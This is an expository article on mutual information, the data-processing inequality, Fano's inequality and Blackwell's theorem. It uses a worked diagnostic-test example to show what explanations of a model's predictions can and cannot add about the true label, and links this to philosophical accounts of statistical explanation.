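# Mutual information and the limits on what explanations can reveal about a target variable

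## Entropy, mutual information and the question about explanations

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, the branch of probability that deals with uncertainty and communication. Researchers have used it to ask what an explanation of a prediction can add to the information the reader already has. The input X is what the predictor observes, such as a medical scan or the text of a review. The label Y is the fact it tries to predict, such as whether the patient is ill. The prediction Ŷ is its guess at Y, and the explanation E is whatever the reader receives as a reason for that guess, such as highlighted words, a list of influential features, a similar past case or a paragraph of reasoning.

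Readers often predict Y better once they have E. But in most of machine learning, a program computes E from X, or from X and Ŷ, where Ŷ itself comes from X, so a reader who already has X would seem to learn nothing new from E.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are a clear example of the puzzle. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), He, Fan and colleagues erased that text and made the models answer without it. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy. The models had produced all of the erased text themselves by processing the question. A well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer, so a perfect reasoner would not have needed the text.

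The results for people are more mixed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they also saw similar reviews or highlighted words. Randomly placed highlights were associated with a gain of about 7 points, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between about −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement on average. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written by language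 models brought no meaningful gain in average accuracy but increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions.

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects such an explanation to help must be assuming that the reader makes less than ideal use of the information already available. An ideal reader here knows the joint probability distribution of all the variables and can compute without limit. Whether E contains nothing new for that reader depends on the meaning of "new", which information theory defines exactly.

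### Entropy and conditional entropy

The entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, before the reader has observed anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. Entropy is zero when one value is certain, and highest when all values are equally likely.

In *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, Chodrow (2019) connects the formula to prediction with a card-guessing game. The player states a probability for each suit and receives a penalty, in bits, of −log₂ of the probability given to the suit that came up. The penalty for a confident guess is small if the guess is right and large if it is wrong. Entropy is the lowest average penalty that a player who knows the proportion of each suit in the deck can achieve. With four equally common suits, it is 2 bits. If the dealer first reveals the colour of the card, two suits remain possible and the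 penalty falls to 1 bit.

That remaining bit is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that is left once the reader knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x).

The weighting by p(x) matters, because a value of X that settles the question but almost never turns up is worth little on average.

Suppose a test for a condition returns a score X of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally often. Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, with the chances below.

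| Score X | Chance that Y = 1 | Uncertainty about Y at this score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.286 |

The chances average to 0.5, so before seeing the score, a reader is as uncertain about Y as about a fair coin flip, and H(Y) = 1 bit. The right-hand column applies the entropy formula to each row. At a score of 3, for example, −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286. The four rows average to H(Y|X) ≈ 0.610 bits. No way of reading the score can bring the average uncertainty below that figure, because the outcome itself remains uncertain given the score.

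### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the test, the mutual information is 1 − 0.610 ≈ 0.390 bits. The measure is symmetric. The score has an entropy of 2 bits, of which about 1.610 remain once we know whether the patient has the condition, and the difference is again 0.390. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, so it can detect dependence even when the correlation coefficient is zero.

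Mutual information measures the average reduction in uncertainty, so even good evidence can increase uncertainty in a particular case. For example, a reader who knows only that the score is 2 or 3 gives the condition a probability of 0.8, with an uncertainty of about 0.722 bits. Learning that the score is 2 raises the uncertainty to 0.934 bits, while learning that it is 3 lowers it to 0.286 bits. Averaged over the two cases, learning the score reduces the reader's uncertainty.

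These measures go back to Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper on sending messages over noisy channels that credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. Shannon defined the rate of transmission as the entropy of the message minus the uncertainty about it that remained after reception. Robert Fano later named this quantity "mutual information". One of Shannon's examples shows why the uncertainty has to be subtracted, rather than the number of errors. A line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred transmits about 919 bits a second. Subtracting the ten expected errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong.

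### What a signal adds to another signal

A reader of explanations usually has the input as well, so the quantity of most interest is what E adds about Y for someone who already knows X. This is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;E|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,E).

The chain rule connects it to the plain version. For entropies the rule is H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X): the uncertainty about a pair is the uncertainty about one member plus what is left of the other. In the example that is 2 + 0.610 = 2.610 bits. For mutual information it reads

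I(Y;(X,E)) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;X|E).

The information that X and E together give about Y equals what one of them gives alone plus what the other adds once the first is known. The total is the same whichever comes first, but the order can greatly change how much of it is attributed to each.

The test score shows how much a fact's contribution can depend on the order in which the facts are learned. The score is determined by two yes-or-no facts, whether it is high (2 or 3) and whether it is extreme (0 or 3). Learning only whether it is high gives 1 − 0.722 ≈ 0.278 bits about the condition. Learning only whether it is extreme gives none, because half of the patients with extreme scores have the condition, and so do half of the rest. But for a reader who already knows whether the score is high, learning whether it is extreme adds about 0.112 bits, which brings the total to the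 full score's 0.390 bits. In the other order, "extreme" contributes 0 bits and "high" contributes 0.390.

How informative a signal is depends on what else the reader knows. Other information can make a useless fact informative or an informative fact useless. The second happens with "high", which reveals 0.278 bits to a reader who has no other information and adds zero bits for a reader who can see the score. Much of the disagreement over explanations depends on which of these readers people have in mind.

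### What the chain Y → X → E asserts

The zero in that last case comes from the way the explanation arose. Probabilists write Y → X → E, and call it a Markov chain, when E depends on Y only through X:

p(e|x, y) = p(e|x) for all values that can occur.

Among patients with the same score, those with the condition receive each explanation at the same rate as those without it. This is equivalent to I(Y;E|X) = 0. Together with the chain rule, it implies the data-processing inequality, I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

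The arrows do not stand for causes. The chain also holds in reverse, as E → X → Y, and it holds whether the illness caused the score or something the score measures caused the illness. E does not have to be a fixed function of X either. A language model that samples its words at random still satisfies the condition, provided that the randomness is independent of Y given X.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this to school algebra, where a tutoring system has to work out which misconception lies behind a pupil's wrong answer. If a fixed model generates its reasoning from the problem, the pupil's answer and independent randomness, the reasoning has zero conditional mutual information with the pupil's misconception given the problem and the answer, however long it is. Another answer from the pupil, or the pupil's written working, can add information because it is a new observation, and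 a correct analysis has to count it as part of what the reader knows.

Whether the condition holds depends on who or what produced the explanation and from what information, not on the wording. A program that reads the score and prints "the score is high" satisfies it. A nurse who writes the same four words only after seeing a positive biopsy violates it, because among patients with equal scores, the note now varies with whether they have the disease.

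### Three questions about an explanation

"Is this explanation informative?" can mean at least three things. One is how much the explanation E reveals about the label Y. I(E;Y) measures this for a reader with no other evidence, and I(Y;E|X) measures it for a reader who has the input X.

The question can also be how much E reveals about the model's prediction Ŷ, or about the rule that produced it. An explanation can be informative about Ŷ without being informative about Y. Suppose a poor model predicts the condition whenever the score is extreme, and is right only half the time. The explanation "the score is extreme" determines the model's prediction, so it carries 1 bit about Ŷ, but it carries 0 bits about Y. A better model predicts the condition whenever the score is high, and is right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation "the score is high" carries 0.278 bits about Y. It also carries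 1 bit about that model's prediction, so the two explanations are equally good accounts of what the models did.

Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) defines the "relevance" of an explanation as I(X;E) and its "predictive informativeness" as I(Y;E). It describes predictive informativeness both as information about the model's result and as a reduction of uncertainty about the prediction target. These are the same if the target is the model's own output. Otherwise, they can differ as widely as in the example above.

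The remaining question is whether a particular reader, human or program, predicts better with E than without it. Suppose someone can see the score but doesn't know whether high scores point to the condition or away from it, and so guesses at random. A note that high scores point to the condition raises this reader's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. The same note does not help an ideal reader, who already knows the distribution. A false note that low scores point to the condition would lower a trusting reader's accuracy to 20 per cent. Mutual information cannot represent this harm, because it is never negative. It describes the best use anyone could make of a signal, and real readers may do worse or may need help to extract information they already have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of decryption, which adds no Shannon information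 but makes a text far more useful to any actual reader.

Experiments with people have measured all of these, often under the name "understanding". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures used in 32 such studies. Some researchers show participants the model's prediction and explanation, ask for a final decision, and score it against the true label. Others ask participants to guess what the model would predict, or how its output would change if the input were different. Others measure trust by checking whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. When there are only two possible labels, the trust measure is closely tied to the question about the label, because anyone who sees the prediction and knows whether it is wrong can work out Y.

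Chen and colleagues argue that the results need not agree. An explanation derived from the model may help people predict what the model will do, but it cannot improve their understanding of the true label or of the model's mistakes unless we assume they bring their own knowledge of the task. With that knowledge, it might improve both. A radiologist who knows where the prostate lies can notice that a model has highlighted the wrong part of the scan and discount its prediction.

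## Proof that a function of the input cannot add information about the label

Chen and colleagues' point about the true label, that an explanation derived from a model cannot by itself improve anyone's understanding of it, follows from a short theorem. The data-processing inequality holds whenever Y → X → E is a Markov chain:

I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

An ideal reader who sees only the explanation learns no more about the label, on average, than one who sees only the input. The proof also shows that I(Y;E|X) = 0, meaning that an ideal reader who has the input learns nothing more about the label from the explanation. This second result matters more for most people who receive an explanation, because they can also look at the case it explains.

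### The proof

Suppose the reader knows a patient's score x and then receives the explanation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the label becomes

p(y|x, e) = p(y|x) × p(e|x, y) / p(e|x).

The Markov chain requires p(e|x, y) = p(e|x), so the fraction equals 1 and p(y|x, e) = p(y|x). An ideal reader who has the score therefore gives the condition the same probability before and after reading the explanation. This is true for every score and every explanation that can accompany it, so H(Y|X,E) equals H(Y|X), and their difference I(Y;E|X) is zero. The reader's probability stays the same in every case, so the zero does not come from gains and losses that cancel out.

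The inequality itself takes one more step. Chodrow proves it with the chain rule, which splits the information that X and E together give about Y in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;X|E).

The term I(Y;E|X) is zero, which leaves

I(X;Y) = I(E;Y) + I(Y;X|E).

The last term is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of E. None of them can be negative, so dropping the term gives the inequality.

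The dropped term equals the information about Y that the explanation loses. In the test example, an explanation that gives only "high" or "low" carries 0.278 of the score's 0.390 bits, so it loses 0.112 bits.

### Fixed and random explanations

The simplest case is a deterministic explanation, E = g(X), such as the output of a fixed program that highlights the same words every time it receives the same review. Here x determines e whatever the label is, so the Markov chain holds automatically. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives an intuitive reason for the inequality in this case, which is that mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on their names. A function that gives each value a new name therefore leaves mutual information unchanged, while a function that merges values, as "high" merges 2 and 3, can lower it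 but cannot raise it.

If an explanation involves chance, as sampled text does, we can write it as E = g(X,R), where R is all the random numbers the program used. The Markov chain still holds if R is independent of Y given X.

Suppose the program that prints "high" or "low" prints the wrong word one time in ten, at random. Of the patients for whom it prints "high", 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent have the condition. The remaining uncertainty about the condition is about 0.827 bits, so the noisy word provides about 0.173 bits of information, down from 0.278. Neither version adds any information about the condition for a reader who already has the score.

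R must be independent of Y given X, because independence from Y alone is not enough. Suppose X and R are two separate tosses of a fair coin, and Y records whether they match. R alone gives no information about Y, but someone who has seen X can determine Y from an explanation that reveals R. A sampler that draws its random numbers without reference to the patient meets the condition, because those numbers are independent of X and Y together. A program that takes its random seed from the patient's file number might not meet it if the hospital assigns file numbers by ward.

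The result also applies to several outputs together and to several steps in a row. If a model computes a prediction from X, writes out its reasoning and then summarizes that reasoning, the three outputs together give an ideal reader who has X no additional information about Y. Each step can lose information that no later step can restore without going back to X. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, note that the layers of a neural network form this kind of chain.

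All of this concerns averages over a known distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi also describe a version for single objects, which Leonid Levin first proved. In this version, the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the information one text holds about another is how much shorter the program for the second can be when the first is available. Processing a text with a program can increase its information about another text by at most roughly the program's length. If the processing is random, the chance of gaining d bits shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ.

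The allowance for the program's length makes intuitive sense for trained models, because a model stores facts in its parameters and its output can pass them on to a reader who lacks them. The Shannon version does not count these facts as added information, because an ideal reader already knows the joint distribution.

### Two statements that are easy to confuse

The inequality I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which people often cite as the reason explanations cannot add information, compares someone who has only the explanation with someone who has only the input. It can hold even when the explanation adds information to the input.

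Suppose a colleague who has not seen the score gives an opinion that is right 60 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the score. The opinion carries about 0.029 bits about the condition, compared with the score's 0.390, so the inequality holds. But the opinion still adds about 0.016 bits for a reader who has the score, because the colleague assessed the patient separately.

If E carried more information about Y than X does, as a biopsy result might, then E could not have come from X alone. When the inequality I(Y;E) ≤ I(Y;X) holds, we learn little about where the explanation came from. E is useless to an ideal reader of X exactly when I(Y;E|X) = 0, and proving this equality requires the Markov chain as a premise.

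### When an explanation loses nothing

The identity in the proof shows when the inequality becomes an equality. E carries as much about Y as X does exactly when I(Y;X|E) = 0, which means that

p(y|x) = p(y|e) for every x that can produce e.

Statisticians then call E sufficient for Y. Ronald Fisher wrote that such a statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Grünwald and Vitányi, who quote him, give the example of repeatedly tossing a coin with unknown bias. The number of heads is sufficient for the bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. The number of heads immediately followed by another head is not sufficient.

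"High" fails the condition because it covers both a score at which the chance of illness is 0.65 and one at which it is 0.95. A program that printed the chance itself would meet the condition, since for any input x, the probabilities of the labels given x are a sufficient summary of x. A number given without reasons can therefore carry all of the input's information about the label, while a paragraph of sensible reasons may carry less.

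Carrara and Ernst (2017), in *On the Upper Limit of Separability*, use this fact to check classifiers in particle physics. These classifiers use many measured variables to separate the collisions physicists are looking for from background events. A perfectly trained network reduces those variables to a single number, which is the same for all measurements with the same ratio of signal to background. This reduction leaves the mutual information with the class unchanged. If a network's output carries less information about the class than the original variables, the network has not extracted everything it could.

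### From bits to error rates

Most people who use a medical test want to know how often they will be wrong more than how many bits of information the test carries. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any prediction rule can reach from a signal. For the score, the best rule is to predict the condition when the score is 2 or 3. This rule is wrong 5, 35, 35 and 5 per cent of the time at the four scores, so the Bayes error is 0.20.

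Fano's inequality uses the conditional entropy of Y given X to put a lower bound on the error rate. Let P be the error rate of some rule that guesses Y from X, let K be the number of possible labels, and let W be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The proof again expands one quantity in two ways, this time the joint entropy of Y and W given X.

- Learning Y first leaves no uncertainty about W, because the input fixes the guess, and the guess and the label together fix whether it was wrong. The total is therefore H(Y|X).
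- Learning W first resolves at most h(P) bits, where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If the guess was right, the reader then knows the label. If it was wrong, K − 1 labels remain, with an uncertainty of at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

Putting these together gives

H(Y|X) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1).

With two labels, the last term is zero, and the inequality becomes H(Y|X) ≤ h(P). The score leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label, and h(P) reaches that value at P ≈ 0.150, so any rule that uses only the score must have an error rate of at least about 0.150.

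There is also an upper bound on the Bayes error for a binary label. On a graph, h(p) curves above the straight line that joins 0 bits at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = ½. At any score where the best guess is wrong with probability p, the uncertainty is therefore at least 2p bits. Averaging over the scores gives

Bayes error ≤ ½ H(Y|X).

For the test, this is 0.305, so the true figure of 0.20 lies between the two bounds.

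Other tests that leave the same 0.610 bits of uncertainty could have a Bayes error at either end of the range. If every result left a 15 per cent chance of error, the Bayes error would be 0.150. If 61 per cent of the results left both labels equally likely and the rest determined the label, it would be 0.305. The best guess from the second test is wrong about twice as often, though both tests carry the same information about the label.

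| What the reader sees | Bits about Y | Lower bound on error | Bayes error | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.390 | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.305 |
| "High" or "low" | 0.278 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.361 |
| "High" or "low", wrong one time in ten | 0.173 | 0.260 | 0.26 | 0.413 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The lower bound is exact for "high" or "low" because both words leave the same 20 per cent chance of error. With more labels, it can be very loose. Someone who knows only the colour of a playing card has 1 bit of uncertainty about its suit and will guess wrongly 50 per cent of the time, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only about 19 per cent.

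These bounds are too wide to show that processing never lowers the Bayes error. The table shows only that the error from "high" or "low" is at least 0.200 and that the error from the score is at most 0.305. Turgeman and Tirer state the result as a separate theorem for two classes, and a simple argument proves it for any number of classes. Someone who has X can generate an explanation the same way E was generated, drawing fresh random numbers if necessary, and then apply the best rule for guessing Y from E. By the Markov chain, the new explanation has the same joint distribution with Y as E does, so the rule has the same error rate. The best rule for guessing Y from X is at least as accurate as this procedure.

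If the reader has both X and E, the probabilities of the labels are the same as with X alone, so the best guess is the same too.

Processing need not raise the Bayes error either. Reducing the score to "high" or "low" loses 0.112 bits, more than a quarter of the score's information, but the Bayes error stays at 0.20. The lost information is about how certain a prediction should be. Someone who sees the score predicts the condition at both 2 and 3, but knows that the prediction is much more likely to be right at 3. That difference can still matter when some mistakes are worse than others.

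The theorem is about the best possible rule. In their main result, Turgeman and Tirer prove that some kinds of processing do reduce error for a classifier that has to learn from a limited number of examples.

### Information as a grade for statistical explanations

Philosophers of science were using the same quantity to grade explanations by 1970. Carl Hempel had held that explaining an event means giving an argument that shows it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that an argument can do this with irrelevant facts. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C gets over a cold in a week, but so does nearly everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

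Salmon proposed that an explanation should divide the relevant population into groups, give the probability of the outcome in each group, and say which group the case belongs to. Each group must be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change the probability. The outcome doesn't have to be likely. Untreated syphilis explains a case of paresis, a late complication of the disease, even though only a small percentage of untreated patients develop it.

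James Greeno's *Theoretical Entities in Statistical Explanation* (1970) proposes a score for theories of this kind. It divides the variables into a set S that explains and a set M to be explained, such as fever, coughing and rashes. The score is the information the theory transmits, H(S) + H(M) − H(S,M), which is the mutual information between S and M. For the test, it is 2 + 1 − 2.610 = 0.390 bits. As Shalizi notes in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, Greeno also proved a simple form of Fano's inequality for two-valued outcomes, apparently without having heard of Fano's.

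The score applies to a whole theory. Greeno argued in *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970) that grading a theory's overall explanatory power was less problematic than grading explanations of single events by how probable they make those events.

A coarse group is a function of the fine group, just as "high" is a function of the score, so by the data-processing inequality a finer division of cases never gives less information about the label than a coarser one. Salmon's own measure, four times the variance of the group probabilities, behaves the same way here. It is 0.45 for the four scores and 0.36 for "high" and "low".

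However, a finer division does not always carry more information. Splitting the patients at each score by whether someone has cast a spell on them leaves the information at 0.390 bits. Greeno's measure does not penalise this useless split, whereas Salmon forbids it, partly because it leaves fewer cases in each group for estimating probabilities. Salmon asks for the broadest groups that are still homogeneous. Shalizi points out that membership of these groups is a sufficient statistic, so the division keeps all the information that the original variables carry about the label. Salmon's homogeneity requirement is therefore the equality condition of the data-processing inequality, and his ban on irrelevant splits selects the coarsest division that meets it.

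Salmon's treatment of symptoms comes even closer to the question about explanations of predictions. A sudden drop in a barometer reading makes a storm more probable, but we would not say that it explains the storm. Borrowing a term from Hans Reichenbach, Salmon says that the drop in atmospheric pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm. In general, D screens off C from Y when

p(y|c, d) = p(y|d) ≠ p(y|c).

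Once we know the pressure, the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm, but the pressure still matters if we know only the reading.

The equation on the left is the conditional independence from the proof. If we replace the pressure with X and the reading with E, it is the premise of the Markov chain. If we reverse the roles, so that E makes X irrelevant, it is the condition for equality. In that case the inequation on the right fails, because X and E give the same probabilities, and neither screens off the other in Salmon's strict sense. When E does lose information, as "high" does, the score screens it off. Salmon's rule is that a screened-off property "no longer has explanatory value". By that rule, once we know the score, "the score is high" has no value in explaining why a patient is ill, though it may still explain why a model predicted illness.

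Critics doubted that transmitted information measures explanatory power, partly because it depends on how common each starting condition is. *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* argues that no plausible measure of explanatory power should depend on this. Suppose a screening clinic uses the same test on healthier people, so that 85 per cent of them score 0 and 5 per cent get each of the other scores. The chance of illness at each score is unchanged, but the information falls from 0.390 to about 0.233 bits. The fall is reasonable for a measure of the average value of seeing a score, but odd for a measure of how well the test's theory explains illness, since the theory is the same in both clinics.

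Hanna (1978), in *On Transmitted Information as a Measure of Explanatory Power*, objected that Greeno's measure does not separate explaining from describing. A theory can fit the outcomes well because its author used those outcomes to set its parameters. Hanna wanted to credit the theory only with the information that comes from the explanatory variables.

Greeno also tried to show that appealing to unobserved entities could increase the information transmitted. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon recalls showing at the time that the attempt, though attractive, would not work. The data-processing inequality suggests one obstacle. If we have to infer a hidden entity's state from the variables we already observe, the inferred state is a function of those variables, so it cannot contain more information about the outcome than they do.

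Richard Jeffrey, whose essay appeared in the same volume as Salmon's and Greeno's, gave an example of explanation without information. Asked why ten coin tosses came out in a particular order, Jeffrey would answer that the coin was fair and the tosses independent, and would regard that as a complete explanation. Shalizi observes that Greeno would have to give this explanation a strength of zero, since it does nothing to narrow down the outcome, and would also have to accept that no stronger explanation is possible.

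## What the limit means for decisions, and why bits do not rank explanations

Reducing the test score to "high" or "low" loses more than a quarter of its information about the condition but leaves the error rate at 20 per cent. Whether the loss matters depends on what the reader will do. A doctor prescribing a harmless pill can act on a fairly likely diagnosis, while a surgeon may need to be almost certain.

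### The value of a signal

Decision theorists value a signal by the payoff it makes possible. Suppose the reader chooses an action a and receives a payoff u(a, y) that depends on the action and the true label. An ideal reader who observes a signal V picks the action with the highest expected payoff given V. Averaged over the values of V, this yields

R(V) = Σ p(v) max_a Σ p(y|v) u(a, y).

Without a signal, the reader has to choose the same action in every case, and the best expected payoff is R(∅) = max_a Σ p(y) u(a, y). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅). It is never negative, because an ideal reader can ignore the signal.

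Suppose operating has a value of +1 if the patient has the condition and −9 if not, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the chance of the condition is p, the average value of operating is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, so the surgeon should operate only when p is above 0.9. With no signal, the chance is 0.5, so the surgeon never operates and the value is 0. With the score, the surgeon operates on patients who score 3, whose chance of having the condition is 0.95. Each of these operations has an average value of 0.5, and a quarter of patients score 3, so the score is worth 0.125 per patient.

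The explanation "high" or "low" is worth nothing by itself in this decision, because the surgeon would not operate in either case. Even after "high", the chance is 0.8 and operating would lose 1 on average.

The gap depends on the stakes. If the loss from a needless operation is 1 instead of 9, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance is above 0.5, and both signals are worth 0.3. The score and the word lead to the same actions whenever the threshold for operating lies between 0.35 and 0.65. In a similar example from Guo and colleagues, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount ε. The doctor should order the biopsy when the chance of disease is above ε.

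### Blackwell's theorem

Which of two signals is more useful can depend on the decision-maker's payoffs. Blackwell's theorem gives the conditions under which one signal is at least as useful as another whatever the payoffs.

A garbling of V is a signal that someone could make from V by a fixed, possibly random, procedure that uses nothing else about the label. Formally, W is a garbling of V if there is a table of probabilities q(w|v) such that

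p(w|y) = Σ q(w|v) p(v|y) for every w and y,

where the sum runs over the values of V. The theorem states that R(V) ≥ R(W) for every set of actions and every payoff function exactly when W is a garbling of V.

Whether one signal is a garbling of another depends on how the two relate to the label, not on how they were produced. "High" or "low" is a garbling of the score. So is the opinion of the colleague who is right 60 per cent of the time, even though the colleague never saw the score. Anyone with the score can produce a signal as informative about the label as the opinion by reducing the score to "high" or "low" and then swapping the word one time in three. Someone choosing between the two should therefore take the score, whatever the stakes. The opinion can still help someone who already has the score, because the two together are not a garbling of the score alone.

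Several people contributed to the proof of the theorem. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had proposed comparing experiments by the losses a statistician could achieve with them. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never better than the original, but proved the converse only for labels with two values. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that does not require finitely many outcomes.

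The easy direction uses the same argument as for the Bayes error. Someone who has V can simulate W and act on the result as a reader of W would, so the best use of V achieves at least R(W).

For the converse, suppose V is at least as good as W in every decision. We need to find a procedure that turns V into W. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a short proof that uses a game between two players, whom we can call the imitator and the critic. The imitator chooses a procedure for turning V into an imitation of W. The critic chooses a table of losses between 0 and 1, one for each combination of a value of W and a label. The critic's score is the average loss from the imitation minus the average loss from the real W, counting all labels as equally likely. (Changing the base rates has the same effect as rescaling the payoffs, so this does not restrict the result.)

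1. Any table is a decision problem in which the actions are the values of W. Since V is at least as good as W in that problem, the imitator can answer any one table with a procedure that keeps the critic's score at zero or below.
2. Games of this kind have an equilibrium, so there is a single procedure that keeps the score at zero or below against all tables.
3. Suppose this procedure produced some value of W too often for some label. The critic could then set a loss of 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, and would get a positive score. So no probability is too high. The probabilities for each label add up to 1, so none is too low either, and the imitation has exactly the distribution of W.

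A plot of the best payoff against the reader's probability for the condition also shows the result. Each action gives a straight line, and the best payoff follows whichever line is highest, so the curve is convex. Garbling averages probabilities, and on a convex curve the payoff at the average probability is never higher than the average of the payoffs at the original probabilities. For example, "high" merges 0.65 and 0.95 into 0.8. In the surgeon's case, the best payoff is 0 at 0.65 and 0.5 at 0.95, which averages to 0.25, but at 0.8 it is 0.

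Mutual information comes from one such curve. In the card-guessing game, the value of a signal is exactly its mutual information with the label, so the data-processing inequality is the easy half of Blackwell's theorem applied to one decision problem. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a signal is better in Blackwell's sense when it reduces every concave measure of uncertainty at least as much as the other signal does, and entropy is only one of those measures. Pruss (2025) makes the same connection for readers who only want accurate beliefs. A rule for scoring beliefs is "proper" if stating your real probability is the best policy under it. One experiment is at least as good as another under all proper rules exactly when Blackwell's condition on convex functions holds.

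### What an explanation adds to a decision

Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to extend the limit on explanations from bits to payoffs. Suppose a program computes E from the input X and the prediction Ŷ. Their Proposition 1 states that, for an ideal reader,

R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ).

Anyone who has X and Ŷ can run the program and produce E, so the three together count as a garbling of the first two, even though E has been added. Deleting E is also a garbling. Since each signal is a garbling of the other, they have the same value in every decision. Guo and colleagues prove this for explanations that are a fixed function of X and Ŷ. The proof also works for randomly sampled text if the randomness is independent of Y given X and Ŷ.

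The corollary applies the same reasoning to the prediction. If the reader has everything the model used, then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), so the prediction adds nothing either. A surgeon who makes ideal use of the score gains nothing from hearing that a model recommends an operation, or why. This remains true if the surgeon has also learned more by examining the patient. It can fail if the model used a scan that the surgeon hasn't seen, because the prediction may then convey some information from the scan.

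R(X) is therefore the highest expected payoff that any reader can reach with X, Ŷ and E. Guo and colleagues call R(X) − R(∅) the "theoretic value of explanation". The name is slightly misleading, since the quantity is the same for every explanation and describes how much a reader can gain from using the input well. They divide it into R(E) − R(∅), which a reader could get from the explanation alone, and R(X) − R(E), which the reader would still have to get from the input. For the surgeon, the explanation "high" or "low" provides none of the available gain of 0.125, but it would provide all of the available gain of 0.3 if the penalty for a needless operation were only 1.

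They also estimated these quantities for a biopsy decision based on chest X-rays, with a payoff of 0.5 for leaving the patient alone. The X-ray was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without it. They tried four kinds of explanation: LIME scores and SHAP scores, which both measure how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, the most similar other case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with a different prediction. The similar cases were worth more by themselves than the LIME and SHAP scores, but even an ideal reader would have gained much less from any of the four than from the X-ray.

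### More bits and worse decisions

If mutual information is the value of a signal in one particular game, it may not rank signals by how useful they are for the decision a reader faces. Suppose that half the time, at random, a signal reveals whether the patient has the condition, and otherwise it is blank. It leaves no uncertainty in half the cases and 1 bit in the rest, so it carries 0.5 bits. A reader who guesses from it is always right when it reveals the answer and right half the time when it is blank, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent. The "high" or "low" signal carries only 0.278 bits but gives 80 per cent accuracy.

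| Signal | Bits about Y | Accuracy | Value if a needless operation costs 1 | Value if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.390 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| "High" or "low" | 0.278 | 80% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Answer revealed half the time | 0.500 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Bits and accuracy differ because they give different weights to the steps between ignorance and certainty. Moving a reader from 50 to 80 per cent sure removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty and prevents 30 mistakes in every 100 guesses. Moving from 80 per cent sure to certain removes another 0.722 bits but prevents only 20 more mistakes. The half-blank signal's information comes from making some cases certain. The surgeon needs that certainty when a needless operation carries a penalty of 9, and in that decision the half-blank signal is worth twice as much as the full score.

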